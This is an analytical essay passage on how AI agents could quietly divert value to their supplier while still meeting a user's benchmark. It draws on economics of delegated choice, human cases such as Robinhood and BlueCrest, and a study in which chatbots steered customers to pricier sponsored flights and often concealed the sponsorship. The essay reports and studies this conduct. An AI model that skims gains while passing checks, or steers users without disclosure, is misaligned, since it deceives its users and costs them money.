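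**Value may be hard to move unseen.** The side deal in the family-business sale needs a willing buyer, and it leaves a contract and payment records that an auditor could find. Moving value can also waste some of it. If only a third of what the owner gives up reaches the supplier, a $300,000 gain for the supplier would cost the owner $900,000, which is more than the headroom, so the agent would fail the test. The supplier could gain at most $200,000 without the agent failing. This waste weakens the motive, although the owner can still lose the whole headroom. It is less of an obstacle when the supplier gains through data or extra traffic to its own services, because no side payment is needed.

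**The agent may not know the benchmark.** A user could commission a valuation and keep it secret. If the agent knew only that the valuation lay between $0.9 million and $1.3 million, it would have to deliver $1.3 million to be sure of passing. This would halve the amount it could safely divert, from $0.6 million to $0.3 million. The precaution would cost little, but the user would have to keep the valuation out of any email account the agent can read. An agent that could beat the benchmark by more could also leave a wider margin and still divert a good deal.

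### The debate over agency rents

Even if all five premises hold, we can't infer from them how much an agent would take. Economists have studied a broader version of this question for decades. They use "agency rent" to mean the extra gain an agent can make when its principal and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this research to answer the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, while people gradually lose control of where society is heading. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treated this as a prediction that more capable agents would take so much that their principals would end up worse off than before.

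Hanson thought it more plausible that rents grow roughly in line with how much we do through agents. If we do twice as much, we lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead. He noted that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as smart as an agent can be, yet the rents in these models tend to be modest. He also gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage their wealth, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable manager. He put the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents.

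If Hanson is right, this is good news for the user of a superhuman agent. If the agent always diverts half the headroom, and the most it could get for the business rises from $1.6 million to $2.2 million, the amount it diverts doubles from $0.3 million to $0.6 million, but the owner's share also rises, from $1.3 million to $1.6 million. The agent passes the benchmark test in both cases, so Hanson's argument is compatible with the one in this section. He also lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden information, hidden actions and more unique agents. A superhuman agent with no close rival would meet all three.

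Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020. They agreed that economic research gives no sign of a catastrophe, but they thought it was weak evidence either way. After searching the research and consulting specialists in contract theory, they found only two models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, however rational the agent is. This assumption doesn't fit an owner who has never heard of the best buyer. The results also depend heavily on each model's details, so Carlier and Davidson doubted that there could be a general answer to how large AI agents' rents would be. They expected harder tasks and weaker monitoring to raise rents, and competition between easily copied agents to lower them.

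Christiano said that ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems saved them up and eventually had more influence than people.

Hanson replied that people can dismiss any theory for having imperfect assumptions, and that those who expect intelligence to make agency problems much worse should build models that show it.

His royal example has an awkward precedent in Edward V of England, who was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III. But adults have also lost thrones to their advisers, so we would have to compare the rates to learn anything about the gap in ability. Also, no court could punish Edward's protector, whereas most economic models assume that someone enforces the contract.

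Economists have since begun to build models of the kind Hanson asked for. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a decision-maker who knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it gains one point, and treating one who doesn't loses one, so without further information the best policy is to treat nobody. An AI then studies a trait that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in it does and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches everything the decision-maker can check. The decision-maker treats the whole larger group and helps no one, which is worse than not asking the AI.

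This shows that a better-informed agent can leave its principal worse off without contradicting any known fact. However, the decision-maker in the example checks only the AI's report, not its results. Anyone who followed up the treated patients would soon notice that none had improved. An agent that has to pass a test of results can't do this much damage, because it must leave the user with at least the benchmark. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also supports Hanson's view of the child's choice. It finds that a capable agent with somewhat different aims can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned but less capable one.

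Market forces could also limit diversion. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's AI agent divides its computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on performance tests without delivering the intended software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on that task. When many agents divert computing power, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work by agents then becomes more profitable, which gives them a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, reducing profits without affecting the agents' scores. That risk weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work.

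Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the equations. These were informed guesses rather than measurements, and the central estimates implied relatively little diversion "for now". The agent also limits its diversion only because it gives some weight to the profits of the firm it works for. A supplier that takes a commission on its user's purchases has no such stake in how good a deal the user gets.

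## When a minimum standard does protect the user

A passenger whose airline owes her a $400 refund can safely judge her agent by the result. She knows the most it can recover is $400, so if she insists on the full amount, the agent has nothing left to divert. Few tasks have a maximum that the user knows in advance. But a minimum standard can also protect a user who knows only roughly how good the options are likely to be, as long as the standard accounts for how many options the agent can search.

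### Accepting only what reaches a threshold

Economists call this problem delegated choice. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes a principal who lets an agent with different preferences pick a project. The principal decides in advance which projects are acceptable and can check the one the agent picks, but doesn't know which others were available. The owner of the family business was in much the same position, since they saw the sale price but not the offers the agent passed over.

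*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) works out how much the user can lose this way. In its main model, the agent examines *n* options, each worth one amount to the user and another to the agent. The user announces which proposals they will accept, and the agent proposes its favourite among the options that qualify. If nothing qualifies, both sides get nothing. The user can't pay the agent to choose better.

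Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that a user who sets the right threshold is guaranteed, on average, at least half of what they would get by seeing all *n* options and choosing the best, however much the agent's preferences differ from the user's.

The threshold, θ, is the median value of the best option, so there is a 50% chance that at least one option reaches it. To see why this works, call the amount by which an option exceeds θ its excess. The best option can't be worth more than θ plus the excesses of all the options, so

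average best value ≤ θ + total average excess

Half the time, some option reaches θ and the user gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2 to the average. The user also gets some of the excess. For any one option, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others reaches θ. The agent then has nothing else to propose, so the user gets whatever excess that option has. Because the options are independent of one another, the user collects at least half of each option's average excess. Adding the two parts gives

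user's average result ≥ ½ × (θ + total average excess)

which is at least half the average best value. The agent's preferences play no part in the argument.

The proof comes from an older problem about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take each one or give it up for good. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who can foresee every prize. Mathematicians call such results prophet inequalities. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that if we line up the options from the agent's favourite to its least favourite, the agent proposes the first one above the threshold, which is the one the gambler would take. Samuel-Cahn's result holds for any order of prizes, so the user's guarantee holds whatever the agent prefers.

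No rule can guarantee more than half in every case. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) shows this with two options. Suppose one is always worth $1, and the other has a 1% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The better of the two is worth $1.99 on average. The agent prefers the safe option, so a user who accepts it always gets $1. A user who refuses it gets the risky option, which is also worth $1 on average. Bechtel and Dughmi found that accepting some proposals at random can help in other cases, but not in the worst ones.

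The guarantee improves if the agent's preferences are unrelated to the user's. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a threshold then secures about 63% of what the best option is worth on average, as long as values vary continuously. With many options, the figure rises to nearly 75% if the user can also see what the agent gains from its proposal and demands more from proposals that benefit the agent more. This supports disclosing commissions, but a user who could learn only the agent's commission or the number of options it had searched would do better with the number of options.

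*Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a broad class of tasks that require choosing several things at once, including the choice of a fixed number of items from a list. The user may have to restrict combinations as well as values. In one example, the agent picks two items out of three. Two are safe and worth 1 each to the user, and the third is worth 12 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing. The agent prefers the safe items, so if the user allows any pair, the user gets 2. If the user allows at most one safe item, the agent adds the third whenever it is worth 12, and the user's average rises to 4 out of a possible 4.75.

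Budgets make the problem harder, because one expensive item can crowd out several cheap ones. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee from 11% to just over 41% for a wider class of choices that includes spending within a budget. It also shows that no rule can guarantee more than about 48% for this class.

### Why the threshold has to keep up with the agent

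To set the median threshold, the user has to know *n* and how the options' values are distributed.

Suppose each option's value to the user follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most options are then worth little and a few are worth a lot. About 37% exceed 1, 5% exceed 3, and fewer than one in 20,000 exceed 10. On average, the best of ten options is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93.

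Let the user accept anything worth at least 1.7. Each option has an 18.3% chance of reaching that level, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.817¹⁰, or about 86.7%. If the agent's taste is independent of the user's, its proposal is effectively a random pick from the options above 1.7. With an exponential distribution, those options are worth 1 more than the threshold on average, or 2.7. The user therefore gets 0.867 × 2.7, or about 2.34, which is 80% of the average best value. (The median threshold would be 2.7 and would yield only about 1.85, because the user would reject everything half the time. It is a safe rule for any distribution, not the best one for this distribution.)

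Suppose a far more capable agent examines a million options and the user keeps the old threshold. The best option is now worth about 14.4 on average. Some option is practically certain to qualify, so the user gets 2.7, or 19% of the best option's value. That is more than the 2.34 they got before, and they may well be pleased. A benchmark taken from human advisers is like a threshold chosen for ten options.

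The results are worse if the agent's taste is the opposite of the user's, so that it proposes the acceptable option the user values least:

| Options | Threshold | Average best value | User's result, independent taste | User's result, opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.93 | 2.34 (80%) | 2.00 (68%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 2.70 (19%) | 1.70 (12%) |
| 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 13.2 (92%) | 12.5 (87%) |

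With the threshold of 12.4 in the last row, the user gets most of the achievable value even from an agent whose goal is the opposite of theirs. But only about one option in 240,000 reaches 12.4, so a user who has only compared ten options at a time has probably never seen one.

A rough estimate of *n* helps a lot, and it is safer to guess low. A user who thought the agent had examined 100,000 options would set a threshold of about 10.2 and average 11.2, or 78%. One who thought it had examined ten million would set a threshold of about 14.7, reject everything two times out of three, and average 5.3, or 37%.

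The user also has to stick to the threshold. If the agent expects them to eventually accept an option worth 5, it can propose one. Refusing is easier for a user who can fall back on a human adviser. The model is too pessimistic in this respect, because in it a user who refuses gets nothing.

The model is too optimistic in another respect, because its agent cannot change the terms of the options it finds. An agent that negotiates can find a buyer willing to pay $1.6 million and accept less in return for a side deal, and it can lower the price of any sale to the threshold this way. The proof of the one-half guarantee then fails, because the user no longer gets the excess over the threshold when only one option qualifies.

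For the exponential values above, trimming does little harm, and a threshold of 12.4 still yields about 12.2. It does far more harm when the achievable value is very uncertain. Suppose an agent is selling a painting that may or may not be by a famous artist. The best price it could get is at least $1,000, with a 1 in 2 chance of at least $2,000, a 1 in 4 chance of at least $4,000, and so on up to $1,024,000. The best price averages $6,000. But if the owner sets a minimum of $8,000, an agent that trims will sell the painting only one time in eight, for exactly $8,000. The owner then gets $1,000 on average, and no other minimum gives a higher average.

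### Users who don't know the distribution

Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* that no rule can guarantee the user any fixed share of the best achievable value if the user has only one agent and knows nothing about how values are distributed. If the user rejects some positive value, such as $500,000, they get nothing when every option is worth exactly that amount. But if they accept every positive value, the agent can propose an option worth $1 when another is worth $1 million. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) use the first of these cases in *Delegating to Multiple Agents* to explain why setting a threshold requires knowledge of the distribution. Competition between several agents can sometimes substitute for that knowledge.

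These are worst cases, and most users know something. A user who delegates the same kind of task many times can also learn from experience. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe 2024 research on algorithms that learn this way even when the agent plans ahead, though the algorithms require values to vary smoothly. They might suit someone who orders groceries every week, but most families sell a business only once, so they can't learn from repeated sales.

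### When checking a proposal is costly

A threshold is useless unless the user can tell what a proposal is worth. Bechtel and Dughmi consider it natural to assume that the user can, since a job candidate comes with a CV and a proposed merger with a detailed analysis. The assumption holds for the price of a business, but it is less convincing for a legal settlement or a tax plan, whose value may not become clear for years. It is especially doubtful if the agent that wrote the analysis understands the subject far better than the user does.

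Suppose the user can't check values and can only rule options in or out by name. Ten options each have a 10% chance of being worth $1 and are otherwise worthless. Someone who could see the values would get 65 cents on average, but an agent that always picks the same favourite gets the user 10 cents. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) shows that the user's share in this situation can shrink roughly in proportion to the number of options.

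More often, the user can check, but checking uses resources. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can lie about the value of any option the user hasn't inspected. It concludes that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best achievable value, even if the user knows the distribution.

For example, suppose each of 100 options has a 1% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worthless, and each inspection costs $99. The best option is worth about $63 on average. But the user gains at most $1 from an option they have inspected, and one they take on trust is worth only $1 on average, because the agent may recommend its favourite whatever its value. A bound in the paper implies that no rule can guarantee the user more than about $1.63. (The paper's own example uses a lower inspection cost and overlooks that the user could inspect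 only when the agent proposes something. The conclusion survives with the higher cost.)

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also compare the user's result with the most that any rule could secure given the inspection costs, which is a fairer test. If consulting the agent is free, the user can get at least a third of that amount by following the better of two simple policies. One is to take the option with the highest average value without inspecting anything. The other is to inspect whatever the agent proposes and accept it if its value, minus the inspection cost, reaches a threshold. If every inspection costs the same, the guaranteed share rises to half.

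These guarantees assume that an agent with nothing to gain either way will do what suits the user. They assume, for example, that when no option meets the minimum standard, the agent will propose nothing and spare the user a pointless inspection. A supplier that also sold inspections would have a reason to build an agent that proposed an option anyway.

### Proofs that no better result exists

For some tasks, an agent can prove that it has found the best possible result. The user then doesn't need to know the distribution or how hard the agent searched.

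Suppose a workshop that makes tables and chairs has 80 planks of wood and 60 hours of labour. A table takes four planks and two hours and earns $50. A chair takes two planks and three hours and earns $35. The agent recommends making 15 tables and 10 chairs, which uses all the wood and labour and earns $1,100.

To prove that no plan earns more, the agent gives the owner a price of $10 for each plank and $5 for each hour of labour. At these prices, a table uses $50 of planks and labour and a chair uses $35, and neither product earns more than that. The workshop's 80 planks and 60 hours are worth 80 × $10 + 60 × $5 = $1,100, so no plan can earn more than $1,100. The owner can check this with a calculator.

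Problems like this, in which both the goal and the limits are simple sums, are called linear programs. The prices solve a second problem, called the dual. Every linear program that has a best solution also has a set of prices that proves the solution is best, though checking the proof for a large program may take a computer. Even imperfect prices can limit the possible shortfall. If the agent's plan earned $1,050 and its prices showed that no plan could earn more than $1,100, the owner would know that the plan was at most $50 short of the best. A gap like this may remain in many practical problems, such as those that allow only whole numbers of products.

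Abdi and colleagues prove their 41% guarantee in a similar way. They assume that every rule in a certain family falls short of the guarantee, derive a long list of linear inequalities from this, and give multipliers that show the inequalities contradict one another. A reader who accepts the inequalities can check the contradiction with exact arithmetic, without knowing how anyone found the multipliers.

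Solved endgames offer the same kind of certainty. Programmers have computed the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from the final positions. A user can look up in the resulting table whether a move throws away a win, and no agent can do better than the table. Earlier in the game there is no such table, so the user can only compare the agent with other players.

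A proof of optimality doesn't settle which of several equally good results the agent should choose. If chairs earned only $25, the workshop could make $1,000 from 20 tables or from 15 tables and 10 chairs. Pricing a plank at $12.50 and an hour of labour at nothing would prove that both plans were optimal. But the first plan takes 40 hours of labour and the second takes 60, so an agent whose supplier earned a fee on every hour could recommend the second with a valid proof. In chess, an agent whose supplier charged by the minute could choose the slowest of several winning moves.

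The owner might prefer to have the 20 hours off, but they never included free time in the goal. The proof covers only what the program contains. It would still be valid if the agent had passed the workshop's customer list to its supplier, or left out a third product that would have earned more than either tables or chairs.

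## Human agents who met the benchmark and kept part of the gain

Regulators and economists have documented several cases in which human agents performed acceptably against a benchmark their clients could see, such as a published price, but the clients still ended up with less money than they could have had.

### Robinhood and the national best quote

When an American buys shares through a phone app, the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills small investors' orders itself. The wholesaler has to match or beat the best price on the exchanges at that moment, known as the national best quote. If buyers on the exchanges are bidding $50.00 and sellers are asking $50.10, the customer will pay at most $50.10. If the wholesaler charges $50.07, the customer saves three cents, which is called "price improvement". The wholesaler might also pay the broker for sending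 the order, which is called payment for order flow.

Both payments come out of what the wholesaler expects to earn from the order, so a broker can bargain for more of one by accepting less of the other. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Robinhood, which charged no commission, did this in 2016 (*In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC*, 2020). At least one wholesaler told the company that large brokers typically got four times as much in price improvement for their customers as they kept in payments. Robinhood offered to accept less price improvement in return for higher payments. Of every dollar the wholesalers gave up, about 20 cents went to customers and 80 cents to Robinhood. When one wholesaler said in 2017 that it would no longer pay so much, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

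A customer who checked a trade against the national quote would have seen nothing wrong. In October 2018, after press reports about its payments, Robinhood announced that its execution "matches or beats" that of other major brokers, citing the share of its large-company stock orders that wholesalers had filled within the national quote. Its staff had just begun comparing its prices with competitors' and could see that most of its figures were worse. A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 found that Robinhood lagged "by a wide margin" in the share of orders that got any price improvement, "no matter how we cut the data".

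The loss grew with the size of the order. On orders of more than 500 shares, Robinhood's customers did over $15 worse on average than its competitors' customers, and on orders of more than 2,000 shares they did over $23 worse. Other brokers were then charging a commission of about $5, so someone who bought ten shares through Robinhood may well have come out ahead. The SEC put the total loss at about $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, counting orders that did worse even after the saved commission. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

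The national quote limited the damage, since a wholesaler could not charge more than the quoted price. But only a comparison with rival brokers could reveal the loss, and Robinhood had avoided making one for two years. In 2017 it had built a program that sent each order to whichever wholesaler had recently given the most price improvement on that stock. This made the wholesalers compete, but only those that had agreed to Robinhood's rates could take part. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found the same fault in the company's reviews of its prices. They covered only the wholesalers it already used, all of which paid it, so they could not show whether others would have given better prices.

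### The same order sent through six accounts

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, measured the differences between brokers directly. They opened six accounts at five brokers and, from December 2021 to June 2022, placed 85,000 orders worth $16 million in all. They sent the same order through several accounts at once, usually for about $100 of a stock, and sold the shares roughly half an hour later. Every account beat the national quote on average, but by very different amounts:

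| Account | Payment to broker (cents per share) | Price improvement (share of the gap between bid and ask) | Cost of buying and reselling, before commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.10 | 47% | 0.07% |
| E*Trade | 0.18 | 36% | 0.20% |
| Fidelity | None | 36% | 0.23% |
| Robinhood | 0.22 | 27% | 0.31% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | Not available | 20% | 0.44% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | None | 19% | 0.46% |
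| Trading exactly at the national quote | – | 0% | 0.62% |

All six accounts would pass the test "no worse than the national quote". Yet a customer who bought and resold $5,000 of shares would lose about $4 through the best account and $23 through the worst.

The table doesn't support the idea that payment for order flow caused the price differences. TD Ameritrade got the best prices even though it took payment, and Interactive Brokers Pro got the worst without taking any. The payments are also too small to explain the differences. TD Ameritrade's customers got 3.4 cents a share more price improvement than Robinhood's, while the two brokers' payments differed by about a tenth of a cent. Schwarz and colleagues found that the same wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for identical trades. One possible reason is that some brokers' customers are better informed about where prices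 are heading, which makes trading with them less profitable, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

An experiment with identical orders can measure how far a broker's prices fall short of the best rival's without showing whether anyone diverted the money. The broker might have sold its customers' price improvement, or it might have negotiated poorly or had customers that wholesalers didn't want.

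A smaller experiment, Levy's *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement*, suggested the opposite. It found that one wholesaler paid TD Ameritrade 10 cents per hundred shares and filled its orders halfway between bid and ask, while the same wholesaler paid Robinhood 75 cents and gave its customers no price improvement. Levy concluded that Robinhood was still accepting worse prices for its customers in exchange for revenue. But the study used about 1,000 trades and compared only two brokers, both of which took payments, so it could not have found an account like Interactive Brokers Pro, which took no payments and got bad prices. For shares in general, the larger experiment is more convincing. It doesn't undermine the SEC's case, though, which rests on what Robinhood said in its negotiations several years earlier, not on a correlation.

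Options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) may be different. CXO Advisory summarises a 2024 experiment in which three of the same researchers placed about 7,000 options trades with six brokers. The cost of buying and reselling ranged from about zero at Vanguard to 7% at Robinhood, and it rose with payment for order flow.

Levy also showed that the national quote is a weak benchmark. It leaves out most orders for fewer than 100 shares and all hidden orders, so better prices are often available. Orders that Levy sent straight to the market beat the quote by 0.04% of the share price on average. Earlier research had put price improvement at 0.05% to 0.09%, so customers could have had about half of it or more without a wholesaler.

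Carelessness can also leave customers with poor prices. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) studied 150,000 trades and found large, lasting differences between wholesalers in what they charged the same broker's customers. Many brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, and some consistently sent more to the expensive wholesalers.

### Pharmacy benefit managers

American employers that pay for their workers' medicines usually hire a pharmacy benefit manager to negotiate drug prices and pay the pharmacies. The contract often guarantees a minimum discount off a published list price. Suppose a drug's list price is $1,000 and the guaranteed discount is 80%. The employer pays $200, and the manager has kept its promise even if a pharmacy can buy the drug for $30. If new manufacturers enter the market and the pharmacy's cost drops to $15, the list price may stay the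 same, and $200 will still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee then no longer reflects what the employer could get, just as a threshold chosen for ten options doesn't when it is applied to a million.

The three largest managers, CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, belong to companies that also own pharmacies. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, reported on 51 specialty generic drugs, including treatments for serious illnesses. The staff found that from 2017 to 2022 the three managers and their own pharmacies took in more than $7.3 billion above the drugs' estimated cost to a pharmacy, marking up many of the drugs by hundreds of percent and some by thousands.

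The managers also made an estimated $1.4 billion from "spread pricing", billing the client more for a drug than they paid the pharmacy. Healthcare Dive reports that they paid their own pharmacies more than outside ones for nearly every drug the staff examined, and that the staff found evidence of managers steering the more profitable drugs to their own pharmacies. Those pharmacies took 68% of the revenue from dispensing specialty drugs by 2023, up from 54% in 2016, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

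The $7.3 billion is revenue, not profit, since pharmacies also pay for workers, storage and delivery. Because the staff compared prices with pharmacies' costs, the figure doesn't show how many clients received the discounts their contracts guaranteed. According to Healio's *Pharmacy benefit managers levy 'very significant markups' on drug prices* (2025), the staff wrote that their report should not be read as prejudging whether anyone had broken the law, and that new legislation might be warranted.

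An employer in this position sees its own bills and the list price. The FTC can order companies to hand over their records, so it could compare a drug's price at a manager's own pharmacy with the price at an outside pharmacy, and compare both with an estimate of the drug's cost. That estimate is a far better benchmark than the list price. A client that knew roughly what its drugs cost could have used that figure to negotiate.

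### BlueCrest's two funds

The hedge fund firm BlueCrest managed $35.3 billion at its peak in 2013. In October 2011 it opened a fund only for its own partners and employees, with strategies much like those of its flagship client fund. Over the next four years it moved 28 portfolio managers, who decide what a fund buys and sells, from the client fund to the internal one, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025). That figure counts anyone with two trading books twice. The SEC (2020) found that the transferred managers included most of BlueCrest's best performers. The executives who decided on the transfers held 93% of the internal fund. Their stake in it reached $1.79 billion, compared with about $619 million in the client fund.

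BlueCrest filled the gap in the client fund with a partly automated system that copied some of the traders' positions at least a day late. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the SEC's order, BlueCrest expected the system to capture 70 to 80% of the traders' profits, but it captured less. Each day's delay cost about 8% of the profit. BlueCrest also kept a larger part of the performance fees the algorithm earned, because it didn't have to share them with a trader on the same terms.

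The clients had no equivalent of the national quote. They could check whether the fund was making money and how it compared with other hedge funds. By the first measure, the algorithm looked passable for a while. It made money in 2012 and lost the client fund only about $4.3 million in 2013, despite a $137 million loss that June. It looked much worse beside the traders it had replaced, but clients could not make that comparison because BlueCrest had not told them that the traders had moved. The trader count it gave investors included some who now worked only for the internal fund.

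BlueCrest's handling of its own money revealed more than the fund's results did. After the losses of June 2013, the internal fund cut its allocation to the algorithm by almost $3 billion, and in August it stopped using the algorithm. By October, the client fund had almost 30% of its capital in the algorithm, and the share kept rising. One internal message described the algorithm as a way to "keep the [External Fund] alive with some risk in it". BlueCrest's script for staff called it "complementary" to the fund's traders.

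BlueCrest's safeguard against this conflict was to have senior people with a duty to investors decide where each trader worked. Those people had their own savings in the internal fund, so the safeguard made the problem worse, as the FCA observed. In *Boardman v Phipps*, the solicitor bought shares that the trust had refused, whereas BlueCrest's clients never got to choose whether to keep their traders.

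The fund's returns didn't reveal the arrangement. In 2014 a consultant who vetted funds for investors saw a mention of the internal fund during a visit to BlueCrest's offices. BlueCrest didn't answer the follow-up questions, and the consultant downgraded the client fund. Press reports followed, and investors withdrew their money. The client fund had shrunk from a peak of $14.5 billion to $2.2 billion when it closed to outsiders in December 2015.

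In 2020 BlueCrest agreed to pay $170 million in the United States without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Of this, $107.6 million was disgorgement, which makes a disloyal agent hand over its gain. In Britain, the FCA decided in 2021 to fine the firm £40.8 million, and BlueCrest challenged the decision. The dispute over whether the FCA could also order compensation was due to reach the Supreme Court in November 2025, but the FCA announced a settlement the month before. BlueCrest agreed to pay $101 million to investors outside the United States and accepted a public censure in place of the fine. It still "does not accept the findings", according to Compliance Monitor's *BlueCrest and FCA settle $101m redress scheme, public censure but no fine*.

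### How estate agents sell their own homes

Estate agents gave researchers a chance to compare what agents do for clients with what they do for themselves on a much larger scale. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that American agents sold their own homes for 3.7% more than their clients' homes and left them on the market 9.5 days longer. The comparison covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, of which agents owned about 3,300, and it adjusted for each home's location, features and condition, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*

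The agents' pay gives them a reason to behave this way. After the buyer's agent and both firms have taken their shares, the seller's agent keeps about 1.5% of the price. On a $300,000 house, holding out for another 3.7% would bring the owner $11,100 before commission and the agent about $167. The agent would have to advertise and show the house for perhaps ten more days to earn that. It is therefore in the agent's interest to advise the client to take the current offer, and a client who knows less about the market than the agent will often agree.

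Very little of this $11,100 shortfall is diversion, because most of the money goes to the buyer, who may have no connection with the agent. The agent loses $167 but gains some free time. A percentage fee can therefore leave the client thousands of dollars worse off for a small benefit to the agent, even though it appears to tie the agent's interest to the client's.

Recent sales of similar homes, the benchmark most sellers use, would not have exposed the problem, because agents with the same incentive handled most of those sales too. If these agents all sell a few percent too cheaply, each client's price will match the neighbours' and everyone will seem to have done well.

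There are more innocent explanations. Agents may own homes that are nicer in ways the data don't record. They may also be in less of a hurry than a family moving for a new job, and a patient seller would wait longer and get more even with a perfectly loyal agent. But Levitt and Syverson also found that the distortions were larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients, which patience alone doesn't easily explain.

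This method is appealing because nobody has to know the achievable value. The agent's own sales show roughly what it can do when it gets the whole benefit, and the client can ask for the same performance. BlueCrest's decision to take its own money out of the algorithm is similar evidence, from a single firm.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The evidence against all of these agents depended on comparing them with peers who were about as able. Robinhood had competitors that traded the same shares, and the managers' own pharmacies could be compared with outside ones. A superhuman agent may have no peer except a rival supplier's agent. The gains it could hide would also be larger. A human expert in a competitive market can hide about a few cents a share or 3.7% of a house price, whereas the agent that sold the family business could have kept more than a third of the business's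 value and still matched the best human adviser.

Comparing an agent's work for clients with its own dealings should remain more useful, because it doesn't require a rival of equal ability. A software agent has no house to sell, but its supplier buys services, rents offices and negotiates contracts. If the supplier uses the same agent for this, customers could ask whether it bargains as hard for them as for the supplier. When the supplier is the buyer, a commission paid back to the supplier is just a discount, so the agent has no conflict of interest. Any difference between how it shops for the supplier and for a similar outside customer would be suspicious.

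This would work only if the supplier disclosed its own purchases and made enough of them to compare. The supplier might keep its best agents for itself, as BlueCrest did with its best traders. The comparison would then show a gap in ability, but users who knowingly paid for a cheaper agent would have no grounds for complaint.

Human agents also have to involve other people. Robinhood needed wholesalers to agree to its terms, and it instructed its customer service staff in writing to "avoid" mentioning the payments. In April 2012 a member of BlueCrest's UK executive committee asked by email whether the firm should tell investors and regulators how many traders had moved. Investigators later read all of this. An AI agent that favoured its supplier without being told to would leave no such messages, though its log of searches and offers might be more detailed than any human broker's records.

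We also know only about the cases that somebody uncovered, so we can't use them to estimate how many agents behave like this. The broker experiment suggests that we shouldn't guess from motives alone either, since one of the accounts with no payments from wholesalers had the worst prices. Exposure was slow too. Robinhood's arrangement ran for about two years before reporters questioned it, and BlueCrest's internal fund had been open for more than two years when the consultant noticed its name.

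## How today's AI agents behave when a supplier's interest conflicts with the user's

Researchers can test an AI model far more directly than anyone could test Robinhood or BlueCrest. They can give the model the same task hundreds of times, pick the sponsor at random and count how often the model favours it. They can also design the task so that they know the best answer.

### Selling a flight to Mumbai

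*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The website's instructions were to favour three sponsoring airlines, with wording such as "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer in New York wanted to fly to Mumbai that day, and the model had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $699, so a customer who took the sponsored flight would typically pay about $750 more.

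Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book the cheaper airline by name, and most models still mentioned the sponsored flight in most of their replies. The table gives the results for five models, and its last column shows how often a model that mentioned the sponsored flight did not make clear that it was sponsored. The ranges cover customers of different incomes and, for some models, answers with and without reasoning.

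| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Of these five, the model that steered customers least was also the least open about the sponsorship, so a customer could not have used disclosure as a sign of loyalty. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. As with the $350 phonograph, an agent can steer its user while saying only true things.

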